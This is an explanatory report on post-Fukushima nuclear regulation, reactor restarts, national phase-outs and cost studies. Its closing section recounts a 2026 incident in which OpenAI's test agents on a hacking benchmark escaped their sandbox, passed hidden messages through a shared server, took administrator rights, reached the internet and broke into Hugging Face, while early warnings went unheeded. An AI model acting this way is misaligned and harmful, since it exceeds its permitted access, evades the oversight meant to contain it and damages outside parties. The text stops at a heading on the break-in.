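The law also gave the NRA the power to make companies upgrade old plants to meet new standards, known as backfitting. Until then the regulator had mostly relied on companies to do this voluntarily. New safety requirements took effect on 8 July 2013, and every existing reactor had to meet them before it could restart. Companies had to recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami each site might face and protect the plant against them. They also had to provide backup power and prepare for a meltdown.

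One especially expensive requirement was that each plant have a "specialised safety facility", a separate backup control room with its own cooling equipment, built to survive a terrorist attack. Companies had five years to finish it after the NRA approved their main construction plans. *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a list by the industry association JAIF, records the NRA's decision in April 2019 to shut down restarted reactors that missed the deadline. The first was Unit 1 at Sendai, in the far south-west, which stopped in March 2020 and stayed shut for most of the year. Before 2011, a Japanese regulator would have been very unlikely to close a working reactor over a construction delay.

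The NRA also rejected the restart of Unit 2 at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast, in November 2024 because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

### The fleet stops

Before the accident Japan had 54 commercial reactors, which generated about 30 per cent of its electricity, according to the US Energy Information Administration. They shut down without a law requiring it. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the owner of Hamaoka, a plant in an earthquake zone south-west of Tokyo, to stop its reactors, and the company agreed. The others stopped one by one for the inspections that Japanese reactors undergo about every 13 months. Companies then could not restart them, because local politicians would not agree and the government had not decided what counted as safe.

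Japan's last operating reactor stopped in May 2012. The government let two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, restart that July under provisional rules, a decision that set off some of the largest street protests in decades. They stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear electricity for almost two years. In August 2015, Unit 1 at Sendai became the first reactor to restart under the new rules.

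Restarts have been slow partly because companies have waited for the consent of local governments as well as the NRA's approval. JAIF notes that this consent is not legally binding, but in practice a governor can delay a reactor that the regulator considers safe, much as American governors did under the evacuation rule. Residents can also go to court. In March 2016 a judge stopped two reactors at Takahama weeks after the first had returned to service, and they stayed shut for about a year.

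The need for local consent also held up TEPCO's other large plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on the Sea of Japan. The NRA approved the plans for Units 6 and 7 in 2017. TEPCO loaded fuel into Unit 7 in April 2024 but was still waiting for the governor's consent when the deadline for the unit's specialised safety facility passed in October 2025. TEPCO then began removing the fuel, and EIA (2026) gives the new restart date as 2029–2030. Unit 6 began commercial operation in April 2026, the first TEPCO reactor to do so since the accident.

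### Fifteen reactors, in late 2026

Companies have permanently closed 21 of the 54 reactors, including all ten in Fukushima prefecture. Of the 33 that remain, 15 have restarted. The World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026) counts 18 that still need permission to restart, and companies had applied for 10 of them by July 2026.

Fewer than 15 run on any one day because of inspections and faults. On 7 August 2026, JAIF's list showed three of the 15 out of service. One was Mihama 3, an almost 50-year-old reactor that staff had shut down in May when steam leaked from its turbine. They shut it down again in September because of a leaking pipe and restarted it on 10 October, according to *日本美滨核电站3号机组反应堆重启* (林, 2026), a report for Chinese state television. Genkai 3 restarted on 27 October, but Genkai 4 was due to stop in mid-November, according to Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*.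 About a dozen reactors were therefore probably running on a typical day that autumn.

Retiring old reactors was meant to be one of the lasting reforms. Fukushima Daiichi 1 was almost 40 years old in 2011, and the old regulator had approved another ten years of operation a month before the accident. The 2012 law limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20. The government said extensions would be exceptional, but the NRA has since approved them for eight reactors.

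In 2023 the Diet loosened the limit on how long reactors may operate. Companies may now leave out the years a reactor stood idle for safety reviews or court orders, so it can run more than 60 years after it first started up. The new law also moved the limit from the nuclear safety law to the electricity business law, which METI administers. The NRA had said in 2020 that the length of operation was a policy question, not a matter for the regulator. It must still check each reactor's ageing at 30 years and at least every ten years after that. Its commissioners approved the change by an unusual four-to-one vote. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said the change did nothing to improve safety. The new rules took effect on 6 June 2025. JAIF counts six restarted reactors already past 40 years.

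This was a partial return to the arrangement before the accident, since the ministry that promotes nuclear power again decides how long reactors may run. The government's motives mainly concern energy supply and have little to do with safety. Japan imports nearly all its oil and gas, and officials expect data centres for generative AI to need much more electricity. In July 2026 the government announced plans to replace between two and five reactors in the 2040s, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

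The same article describes a scandal at the Hamaoka plant that tested the new regulator. In January 2026 it emerged that the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, had falsified data on how well the plant could resist earthquakes. In July the NRA announced that the company had also tried to hide data from its investigators. Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors. Before 2011 regulators had helped companies find reasons not to act. The NRA did not do so here, but 15 years after Fukushima a company had still been willing to deceive its regulator about earthquakes.

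### Reviews in the United States and Europe

Germany decided within months to close its reactors, but most governments reviewed theirs and kept them running. The US NRC appointed a task force of senior staff, who reported in July 2011 that the plants posed no imminent risk. They made 12 sets of recommendations and criticised the NRC for regulating accidents worse than a plant was designed for through a patchwork of rules and voluntary measures added over decades.

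On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders to operating plants. Every plant had to be able to cool its fuel after losing all normal power, using portable pumps and generators if necessary. Plants with containments like those at Fukushima needed reliable vents to release pressure, and all plants needed better water-level gauges in their used-fuel pools. The NRC also told owners to recalculate their earthquake and flood risks. The industry, which had already proposed the portable equipment, set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix that could send more to any plant within about a day.

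The NRC's staff also recommended filters on the vents, to trap radioactive particles, but the commissioners did not require them. TEPCO has installed such filters at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to make the 2012 measures permanent, but dropped a proposal to require plants to protect the equipment against the newly calculated floods and earthquakes. The two dissenters thought dropping the proposal ignored the central lesson of Fukushima, where TEPCO had calculated that a higher wave was possible but had not acted.

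The European Union's leaders asked for a review of every reactor two weeks after the accident. In the "stress tests" that followed, the companies running the plants had to work out what would happen if an earthquake or flood exceeded what a plant was built for, or if it lost all power and cooling, and how much time the staff would have to respond. National regulators checked the answers, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' work. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. Governments argued over whether to include terrorist attacks, and eventually moved that subject into separate, confidential talks.

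In October 2012 the European Commission reported that, based on stress tests, no reactor needed to close but almost all needed improvements. It estimated the cost at 30 million to 200 million euros per reactor. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore cooling if they lost all power or the source of cooling water. A stress test is an engineering calculation and can cover only the failures that the people designing it think of. Still, European owners, unlike American ones, faced a visit from other countries' regulators and a published report.

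### What Japan told the IAEA

Japan informed the IAEA about the emergency within hours, unlike the Soviet Union in 1986, but its later communication drew complaints. On 15 March the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, a former Japanese diplomat, said publicly that he needed more information from Tokyo, and he flew there two days later.

In early April TEPCO released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for far more contaminated water. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. The Japanese government argued that the water was not radioactive enough to harm anyone, but admitted in its June report to the IAEA that it had not given its neighbours adequate notice. The Early Notification Convention left the government responsible to judge whether other countries were at risk, as it did again with the ruthenium cloud of 2017.

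Foreign governments also disagreed about what their own citizens in Japan should do. On the NRC's advice, the United States told Americans to stay 50 miles (80 kilometres) away, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone. The NRC wrongly thought that Unit 4's used fuel pool had run dry. IAEA (2016) concluded that governments often failed to explain such differences, which caused confusion and concern. It also noted that Japan never invoked the Assistance Convention. Many countries helped, the United States most of all, but they arranged this directly with the Japanese government. The agency recommended more training and exercises for notification and assistance.

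### The Action Plan

Amano called ministers to Vienna in June 2011 and proposed that IAEA experts inspect about one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. This would have been a large step, because the agency's safety teams visit a plant only when its government invites them. Russia and Switzerland wanted to go further by making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that China, India and the United States rejected these ideas as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

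In September 2011 all IAEA members endorsed a voluntary Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. It called on governments to assess how their plants would withstand extreme natural events, and encouraged those with nuclear plants to invite an IAEA team at least once in the next three years. Perhaps its most useful change was to the agency's role in an emergency. In March 2011 the IAEA had mainly passed on what Japan sent it, as the 1986 treaty requires. Under the plan it would also analyse the information and tell members how the accident might develop.

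Voluntary reviews had already failed to reveal the problem in Japan. Hibbs points out that Japan reported to the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 2010 that it had put the treaty into effect, although its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The other parties could question this but could not make Japan change it.

### The Swiss amendment

In December 2013 Switzerland formally proposed adding two sentences to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers design and construction. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces them. The first would have required plants to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The second said that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to find and carry out suitable improvements.

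Few governments objected to the first sentence, since new designs were already supposed to meet that standard. According to Hibbs, countries with old reactors, above all the United States, feared that the second would force them to close plants that could not be refitted at a reasonable price. For years, European regulators had required owners to keep upgrading their plants, in electricity markets where monopolies could pass the cost on to customers. American owners sold power in competition with one another, and their regulator preferred cheaper measures like the portable pumps.

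Reactor manufacturers also had an interest in the wording. The French EPR and the Russian VVER are designed to catch molten fuel in a structure beneath the reactor vessel, while the American AP1000 is designed to keep it inside the vessel. Each manufacturer urged its government to ensure that the treaty did not favour a competitor's method.

The United States lobbied against the amendment, and Russia and Canada signalled that they opposed it too, Dahl reported for Reuters in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*. Russia had asked for compulsory standards in 2011 but now opposed a narrower version of them. Besides cost, there were objections to the amendment process, which required a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties, and could take a decade. Nasralla (2015) reported in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* that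 a senior American official said this would distract governments from getting every country to take a full part in the reviews. Other diplomats feared that a stricter treaty would drive reluctant countries away.

The argument about delay is partly sound, because parties to a treaty on protecting nuclear material adopted an amendment in 2005 that was still not in force ten years later. But the risk of delay does not explain why the United States opposed the text of the proposed amendment, since governments could have adopted it and applied it voluntarily while their parliaments debated it.

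The chairman of the talks, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who later became head of the IAEA, decided to seek consensus instead of a vote. On 9 February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. New plants are to meet roughly the Swiss objective. Governments are to assess existing plants regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. The convention had required reasonably practicable improvements to unsafe plants since 1996, so the declaration added little to what the owners of old reactors already had to do. Governments did commit to describing these improvements in their national reports, which other countries can question.

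The Swiss regulator's own announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, quotes its head, Hans Wanner, calling the result a success for Switzerland and the world. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that, without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal had not been achieved. The second statement is closer to the legal position.

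The European Union had meanwhile made a similar objective binding on its members. A directive of July 2014 requires new plants to avoid large or early radioactive releases, and governments must use the same standard to choose reasonable improvements to old ones. Governments must also review one another's plants on a chosen topic every six years. They could agree to the directive more easily because most of their regulators already demanded such upgrades and because an EU court can enforce the law.

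## National phase-outs of nuclear power, and their reversals

Germany had decided to phase out nuclear power before Fukushima, although it is the usual example of a country that gave up nuclear power because of that accident. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed a phase-out law in December 2001, more than 15 years after Chernobyl, and it took effect in April 2002. A later government weakened the law in 2010, then restored most of it in response to Fukushima. Germany closed all 17 of its reactors between 2011 and 2023.

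### Germany's first phase-out law

Organised opposition to nuclear power in Germany predates all three accidents. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg, and the power company eventually dropped the project. Activists from such campaigns helped found the Green party in 1980, and it entered the Bundestag in 1983. Chernobyl then turned the much larger Social Democratic party against nuclear power. The Social Democrats had built reactors while in government in the 1970s, but in August 1986 they resolved to close them all within ten years.

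The Social Democrats were in opposition until 1998, when they formed a coalition with the Greens. The new government negotiated with the power companies for well over a year, mainly to avoid compensating them, and reached an agreement in June 2000. A 2002 law put the agreement into effect. It banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity to generate instead of a closing date. The quotas totalled about 2,620 terawatt-hours, four or five times what Germany used in a year, and assumed a working life of about 32 years per reactor. Companies could transfer quotas from old plants to newer ones. Two small reactors closed, at Stade in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005.

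Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats in 2009. In the autumn of 2010 the coalition extended the operating lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14, arguing that nuclear power was a bridge to renewable energy. In return the companies had to pay a new tax on nuclear fuel and contribute to a fund for renewables. The opposition parties promised to undo the extension as soon as they could.

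### Germany after Fukushima

On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day the government announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for the same period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service and remained shut down.

Baden-Württemberg voted on 27 March. The Christian Democrats had governed the state since 1953, and their premier, Stefan Mappus, was one of the party's most vocal supporters of nuclear power. His party remained the largest with 39 per cent, but the Greens doubled their share to 24 per cent and formed a government with the Social Democrats. Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state.

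Many Germans saw the moratorium as an election manoeuvre, and there was some evidence for this. Three days before the vote, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published minutes of a meeting at which the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, reportedly told industrialists that the coming state elections had put pressure on the government. Brüderle said the minutes had misreported him. But Merkel did not return to the extension after the election. She told the Bundestag in June that Fukushima had changed her mind because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan.

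The government asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of engineers, found in May that German plants were better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima Daiichi had been. An ethics commission, which included church leaders and social scientists, recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The government followed the ethics commission's advice. On 30 June the Bundestag approved the phase-out law by 513 votes to 79, with most of the opposition in favour. The eight reactors that were already shut down never restarted, and the other nine got fixed closing dates from 2015 to 2022.

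The final closure date was close to the one the 2002 quotas would have produced. The effect of Fukushima was therefore to cancel an extension that was a few months old and to close the oldest plants earlier. This helps explain the speed of the decision, since Merkel's government could return to a policy that two other parties had written and the companies had once accepted. Similarly, the American regulator moved fastest after Three Mile Island on measures its staff had already considered.

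The closing dates held until Russia cut off most of its gas to Germany in 2022. The Free Democrats, by then in a coalition with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to keep the last three reactors running into 2024, but the Greens would accept only a short reserve period for two of them. Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled both and let all three run until 15 April 2023, when they closed. The Christian Democrats had objected, but when they returned to power in 2025 they again governed with the Social Democrats, and the owners were already dismantling the plants.

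### What the companies received

The power companies sued over almost every step. A court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the moratorium had been unlawful at the Biblis plant, partly because the authorities had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In the main case, the Federal Constitutional Court held in December 2016 that parliament could speed up the phase-out and that this was not an expropriation. The companies had no claim to the extra years they had gained in 2010. But the state owed them some compensation for 2002 quotas that RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall could no longer use, and for investments companies had made in the few months when they could rely on the extension.

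Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, which the Constitutional Court found inadequate in 2020. The government and the companies settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion and RWE €880 million. Vattenfall dropped a separate investment-treaty claim for more than €4 billion before an arbitration tribunal in Washington. The companies recovered more from the fuel tax, which the court struck down in 2017, forcing the state to refund more than €6 billion.

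### Sweden, Italy and Switzerland

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot ended in a phase-out. Two of them, which together won 58 per cent of the vote, allowed the country to first finish the reactors it was building. The third, with 39 per cent, would have closed the existing reactors within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date. By 1985 the number of reactors had doubled from six to 12.

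Sweden did not meet its 2010 deadline. Its governments closed only two reactors, in 1999 and 2005. Both were at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, and the Danish government had long wanted them closed. In 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. Owners closed four more reactors between 2015 and 2020 because the plants were losing money, which left six.

Sweden has since moved to actively supporting nuclear power. In June 2026 the government decided to take a 60 per cent state stake in Videberg Kraft, a company planning three small reactors near the Ringhals plant (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). In November the four parties about to form the next government agreed to continue this policy (Cunnane, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, 2026). An official inquiry has also proposed compensating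 owners whose reactors close because of political decisions (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas*, 2026). Investors evidently think policy could change again, and Vattenfall, a Swedish state company, had spent nine years in litigation over Germany's change of policy.

Italy gave up nuclear power faster. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, voters supported three proposals on nuclear power by majorities of between 72 and 81 per cent. The proposals removed, among other things, the government's power to impose a site on an unwilling town, but none required a reactor to close. The governing parties took the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general, and the last reactors had closed for good by 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government planned to build new ones, then suspended its plans, hoping to make a second referendum unnecessary.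 The vote went ahead in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, and 94 per cent of those taking part rejected the plans.

Italy's Senate gave final approval to a law for a return to nuclear power in September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) explains that the law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. The law does not authorise any reactors. A poll in June found 55 per cent support for new types of plant, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl. But Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its first nuclear programme, and industry estimates put the cost of a single 300-megawatt reactor at €3 billion to €6 billion.

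Switzerland had voted on nuclear power several times before Fukushima, and in 1990 it adopted a ten-year ban on new plants, a delayed effect of Chernobyl. In May 2011 its government decided not to replace its five reactors. In 2016 voters rejected a proposal to close them after 45 years of operation, and in 2017 they approved a law that banned new reactors and let the existing ones run for as long as they were safe. The law was consistent with Switzerland's proposed amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which would have required old plants to be upgraded but not closed.

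The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new nuclear power plants, but News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) noted that voters would make the final decision. An alliance of left-wing and centrist parties has since submitted more than 131,800 signatures against the change. The referendum could come as early as 28 February 2027, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Supporters of new reactors point out that the country imports about a fifth of its electricity in winter. Opponents say that spending on reactors would take money away from renewables.

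### Belgium and Taiwan

In January 2003, a Belgian coalition government that included two Green parties passed a law to close each of the country's seven reactors after 40 years. The law did not follow an accident. Later governments, worried about electricity supply, gave three of the reactors ten more years, and after Russia invaded Ukraine they agreed to keep the two newest open until 2035. The other five closed between September 2022 and December 2025. Parliament repealed the 2003 law by a large majority in May 2025, before the last two of those closures.

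The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones, from the French company Engie and take on the cost of dismantling them. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagree about the price and have set a deadline of 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to force a takeover if the talks fail (The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026)).

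Some of the closures are probably final whatever the law now allows. Engie cut samples from the reactor vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange 2 to classify the waste, which left both reactors unusable unless the vessels are replaced, according to The Brussels Times' *Reactors in Doel and Tihange unlikely to be restarted after vessel sampling* (2026). The state had to pay about €27 million towards the two reactors that still run, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, in the first six months of their extension (BRF's *Verlängerte Laufzeit von Doel 4 und Tihange 3 kostet mehr*).

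Nuclear power divides Taiwan's two main parties. The Kuomintang built all six operating reactors during its long period in power. The Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, the year of Chernobyl (Global Taiwan Institute, *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot*, 2026). Fukushima made the issue more urgent because Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and in 2014, after large protests, a Kuomintang government mothballed a nearly finished fourth plant. The Democratic Progressive Party won the 2016 election on a promise of a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025 and wrote the date into law.

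Taiwanese voters struck that date out of the law in a 2018 referendum. The government let the licences expire anyway, and the last reactor, at Maanshan, closed in May 2025. A referendum that August on restarting the plant won a clear majority but failed because turnout was too low. On 28 November 2026 voters backed nuclear power again, by 62 per cent to 38. The 7.4 million votes in favour were well over the required quarter of the electorate.

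World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) points out that the vote neither repeals the remaining phase-out provisions nor authorises a restart. The cabinet said it respected the result and would continue to expand renewables. Taiwan's regulator had already finished reviewing the Maanshan restart plan in September, but the plant's owner still needs further safety assessments and approvals. The Kuomintang based its case on the electricity needs of chip factories and the AI industry, and hardly had to argue about Fukushima.

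### Countries that carried on

France committed itself to nuclear reactors after the 1973 oil shock, and by 2010 they produced about three-quarters of its electricity. Neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima changed that commitment. The Socialist François Hollande promised to reduce the share to half by 2025, under a deal with the Greens before the 2012 election, and parliament passed the target in 2015. One plant, at Fessenheim on the German border, closed in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron announced six new reactors in 2022, and parliament dropped the target the following year.

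Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, reviewed the lessons of Fukushima in 2011 and saw no reason to curtail British plants. That June, the month of the German vote, the government named eight sites for new plants. The German companies RWE and E.ON planned to build some of them but pulled out in 2012, partly because of the cost of the phase-out at home. A French company is building the first new plant, Hinkley Point C, and the government approved funding for another, Sizewell C, in July 2025.

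China's government stopped approving new reactors on 16 March 2011 and ordered inspections of existing plants. It resumed approvals in October 2012, under stricter standards and only for coastal sites. Construction of a third reactor at Taishan, in the south, began in November 2026.

### The other reactor at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because cheap natural gas had made its electricity too expensive to sell. In September 2024 the owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart the unit, renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center, and that Microsoft would buy its output for 20 years to match the consumption of Microsoft's data centres. Because the unit closed for commercial reasons, its restart does not reverse any political decision.

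Constellation expects to return the 835-megawatt reactor to the grid in 2027, ahead of its original schedule. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the federal government has lent the company $1 billion for the project and that the NRC found no significant environmental impact. In late September the company was still waiting for an exemption and three changes to its licence. The old licence would have allowed the reactor to run until 2034, and Constellation intends to seek an extension to 2054.

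Two other closed American plants, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, are going through the same process. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) reports that no commercial reactor anywhere is known to have resumed producing electricity after its owner began decommissioning it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, said in the article that restored plants could be safe but that their owners were not spending enough to make them so. He added that most American plants were designed for the extreme weather of several decades ago.

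### Why countries reacted differently

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), published before Chernobyl, offered an explanation for these differences by comparing the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It argued that outcomes depended on how easily outsiders could get a hearing through parties, parliament and courts, and on how well the government could carry out its plans against resistance. Sweden's state was open and effective, so the opposition's demands reached policy. France's was closed and effective, and it built its reactors despite the opposition. In West Germany and the United States, opponents could not win outright but could delay projects for years through the courts and licensing.

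The scheme predicted France well but Sweden less well. Sweden eventually kept half of its reactors, while Germany kept none. Part of the reason is that the German Greens became a party of government, which Kitschelt could not have known in 1986. *The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Western Europe* (2017), edited by Wolfgang Müller and Paul Thurner, gives more weight to party politics. It compares 16 countries and traces changes in nuclear policy largely to competition between parties and the terms on which they formed coalitions.

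The best evidence about voters comes from *How Natural Disasters Can Affect Environmental Concerns, Risk Aversion, and Even Politics* (Jan Goebel and colleagues, 2015). It used large household surveys in Germany, Switzerland and Britain that interviewed some people shortly before the Fukushima accident and others shortly after, so which group a respondent fell into was almost random. After the accident, Germans were significantly more worried about the environment, and more of them said they were very averse to risk. Support for the Greens rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people who lived near a reactor. German worries subsided after the government shut the oldest plants, most clearly among people who lived near them. The study shows that the same news had different effects in different countries, but not why Germans were more receptive to begin with.

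Bettina Wittneben (2012) briefly compared Germany and Britain and suggested five possible reasons for their different responses to Fukushima: imminent elections, the tone of the media, confidence in renewables, the history of protest and a feeling of closeness to Japan. A comparison of only two countries can't show which of these mattered.

Economic explanations start earlier. In *Comparing Electricity Transitions*, Aleh Cherp and colleagues (2017) asked why German and Japanese energy policies were similar until about 1990 and then diverged. Japan's demand for electricity kept growing, and the country had almost no fuel of its own. In Germany, demand stagnated, domestic coal competed with nuclear power, and wind power spread easily from Denmark. By 2011 the German nuclear industry had built nothing for two decades and had fewer allies than Japan's.

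A country's dependence on nuclear power does little to explain whether it chose a phase-out. In 2010 reactors supplied about half of Belgium's electricity and nearly 40 per cent of Sweden's and Switzerland's, yet all three had decided to phase out nuclear power or were about to. Britain got about 16 per cent of its electricity from reactors and China 2 per cent, and both kept using them. Dependence does seem to affect whether a phase-out happens on time. Belgium and Sweden postponed theirs repeatedly, whereas Italy, which got only a few per cent of its electricity from reactors in the 1980s, closed them within three years.

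No accident was enough on its own to cause a phase-out in any of these countries. Germany, Italy and Taiwan had organised opposition to nuclear power before Fukushima, and the parties that could turn that opposition into law either held office or were an electoral threat to those that did. Austria's decision was not prompted by an accident, as its voters narrowly rejected a finished plant at Zwentendorf in November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island.

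### The German estimate of costs and deaths

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data on individual power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The study puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it the value placed on premature deaths from air pollution. It concludes that policymakers would have had to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to justify the closures.

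A rough calculation supports them. Worldwide, five reactor cores have melted or exploded at the three accident sites in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany closed by the end of 2017 would have had one such accident every 400 years. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €175 billion. Spread over 400 years, that is a little over €0.4 billion a year, about a seventh of the study's lower figure. The true odds at a German plant are unknown, and an accident in the crowded Rhine valley could cost far more than Fukushima did, but the gap is large.

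The figure for deaths needs more caution because the economists calculated it from estimates of how much pollution the extra coal burning caused and how pollution affects mortality. Those estimates are well supported on average but cannot identify individual victims. An early version of the study put the total cost at $12 billion a year, with more than 70 per cent of it from 1,100 additional deaths (Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020)), which implies a value of nearly $8 million per death. The published range for the total cost is lower, and it would change again with a different value for a life.

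The estimate depends at least as much on what the closures are compared with. If the alternative was the 2010 extension, the 2011 closures came many years early. If it was the 2002 law, several of the eight oldest reactors had little of their quota left and would have closed soon anyway, so the 2011 decision cost much less than the estimate suggests. The study also assumes that Germany would have built wind and solar power at the same pace with its reactors running. Supporters of the phase-out dispute this because they think the closures helped keep up political pressure for renewables. The published estimate measures the cost of being without the reactors, which is a reasonable thing to estimate but not quite the cost of the 2011 decision.

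### The Japanese estimate

Japan's temporary shutdown of its reactors raised electricity prices sharply because power companies had to import fossil fuel. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts, depending on how much each had relied on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

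A 2019 version of *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that Japan's nuclear shutdown caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 per cent of the population. It compared this with 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the published article omits that comparison. The comparison was always weak, since the official count of deaths linked to the evacuation in Fukushima prefecture later passed 2,300, although an estimate of deaths from the shutdown across all of Japan would also be much higher than the one for 21 cities.

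In those years, the government also ran campaigns asking people to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka (2023) found in *Energy Saving May Kill* that mortality rose on very hot days in regions with stricter saving targets, because people used less air conditioning. Both studies found that using less electricity caused deaths, but one attributes the reduction in use to prices and the other to the saving campaigns. Some of those deaths might have been avoidable with the reactors still off, for example by subsidising heating for old people.

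Estimates from campaigners are weaker. *Save Maanshan*, by the pro-nuclear Anthropocene Institute, estimates 742 early deaths from closing Taiwan's last nuclear plant, assuming that coal replaced all of its electricity. Taiwan's government had planned to generate more power from natural gas than from coal, and gas pollutes the air much less.

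## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, 2026: what happened and who was told

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident, which people compare with the three reactor accidents, killed nobody and wrecked no machinery. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were involved.

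### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions rule out any other method. It is hard to tell in advance whether an attacker can use a weakness, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible for this reason. An agent given one of these tasks can retrieve the flag only by breaking the rules.

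From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. As is common in such tests, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

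Every agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal server, and agents discovered they could leave messages for one another there. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in this server, then got into Hugging Face using both access keys that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems.

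### Alerts in May, June and July

The agents had been leaving messages for two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the first was on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking whether another agent had a missing file it needed. By 26 May agents had found a way through the server to the internet. Around then an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

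On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. By then, agents had given themselves administrator rights on the server, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. This time the responders recognised a serious intrusion. They took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter settings and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

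OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Its public statements in July had not mentioned the earlier alerts, which were the main news in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The break-in

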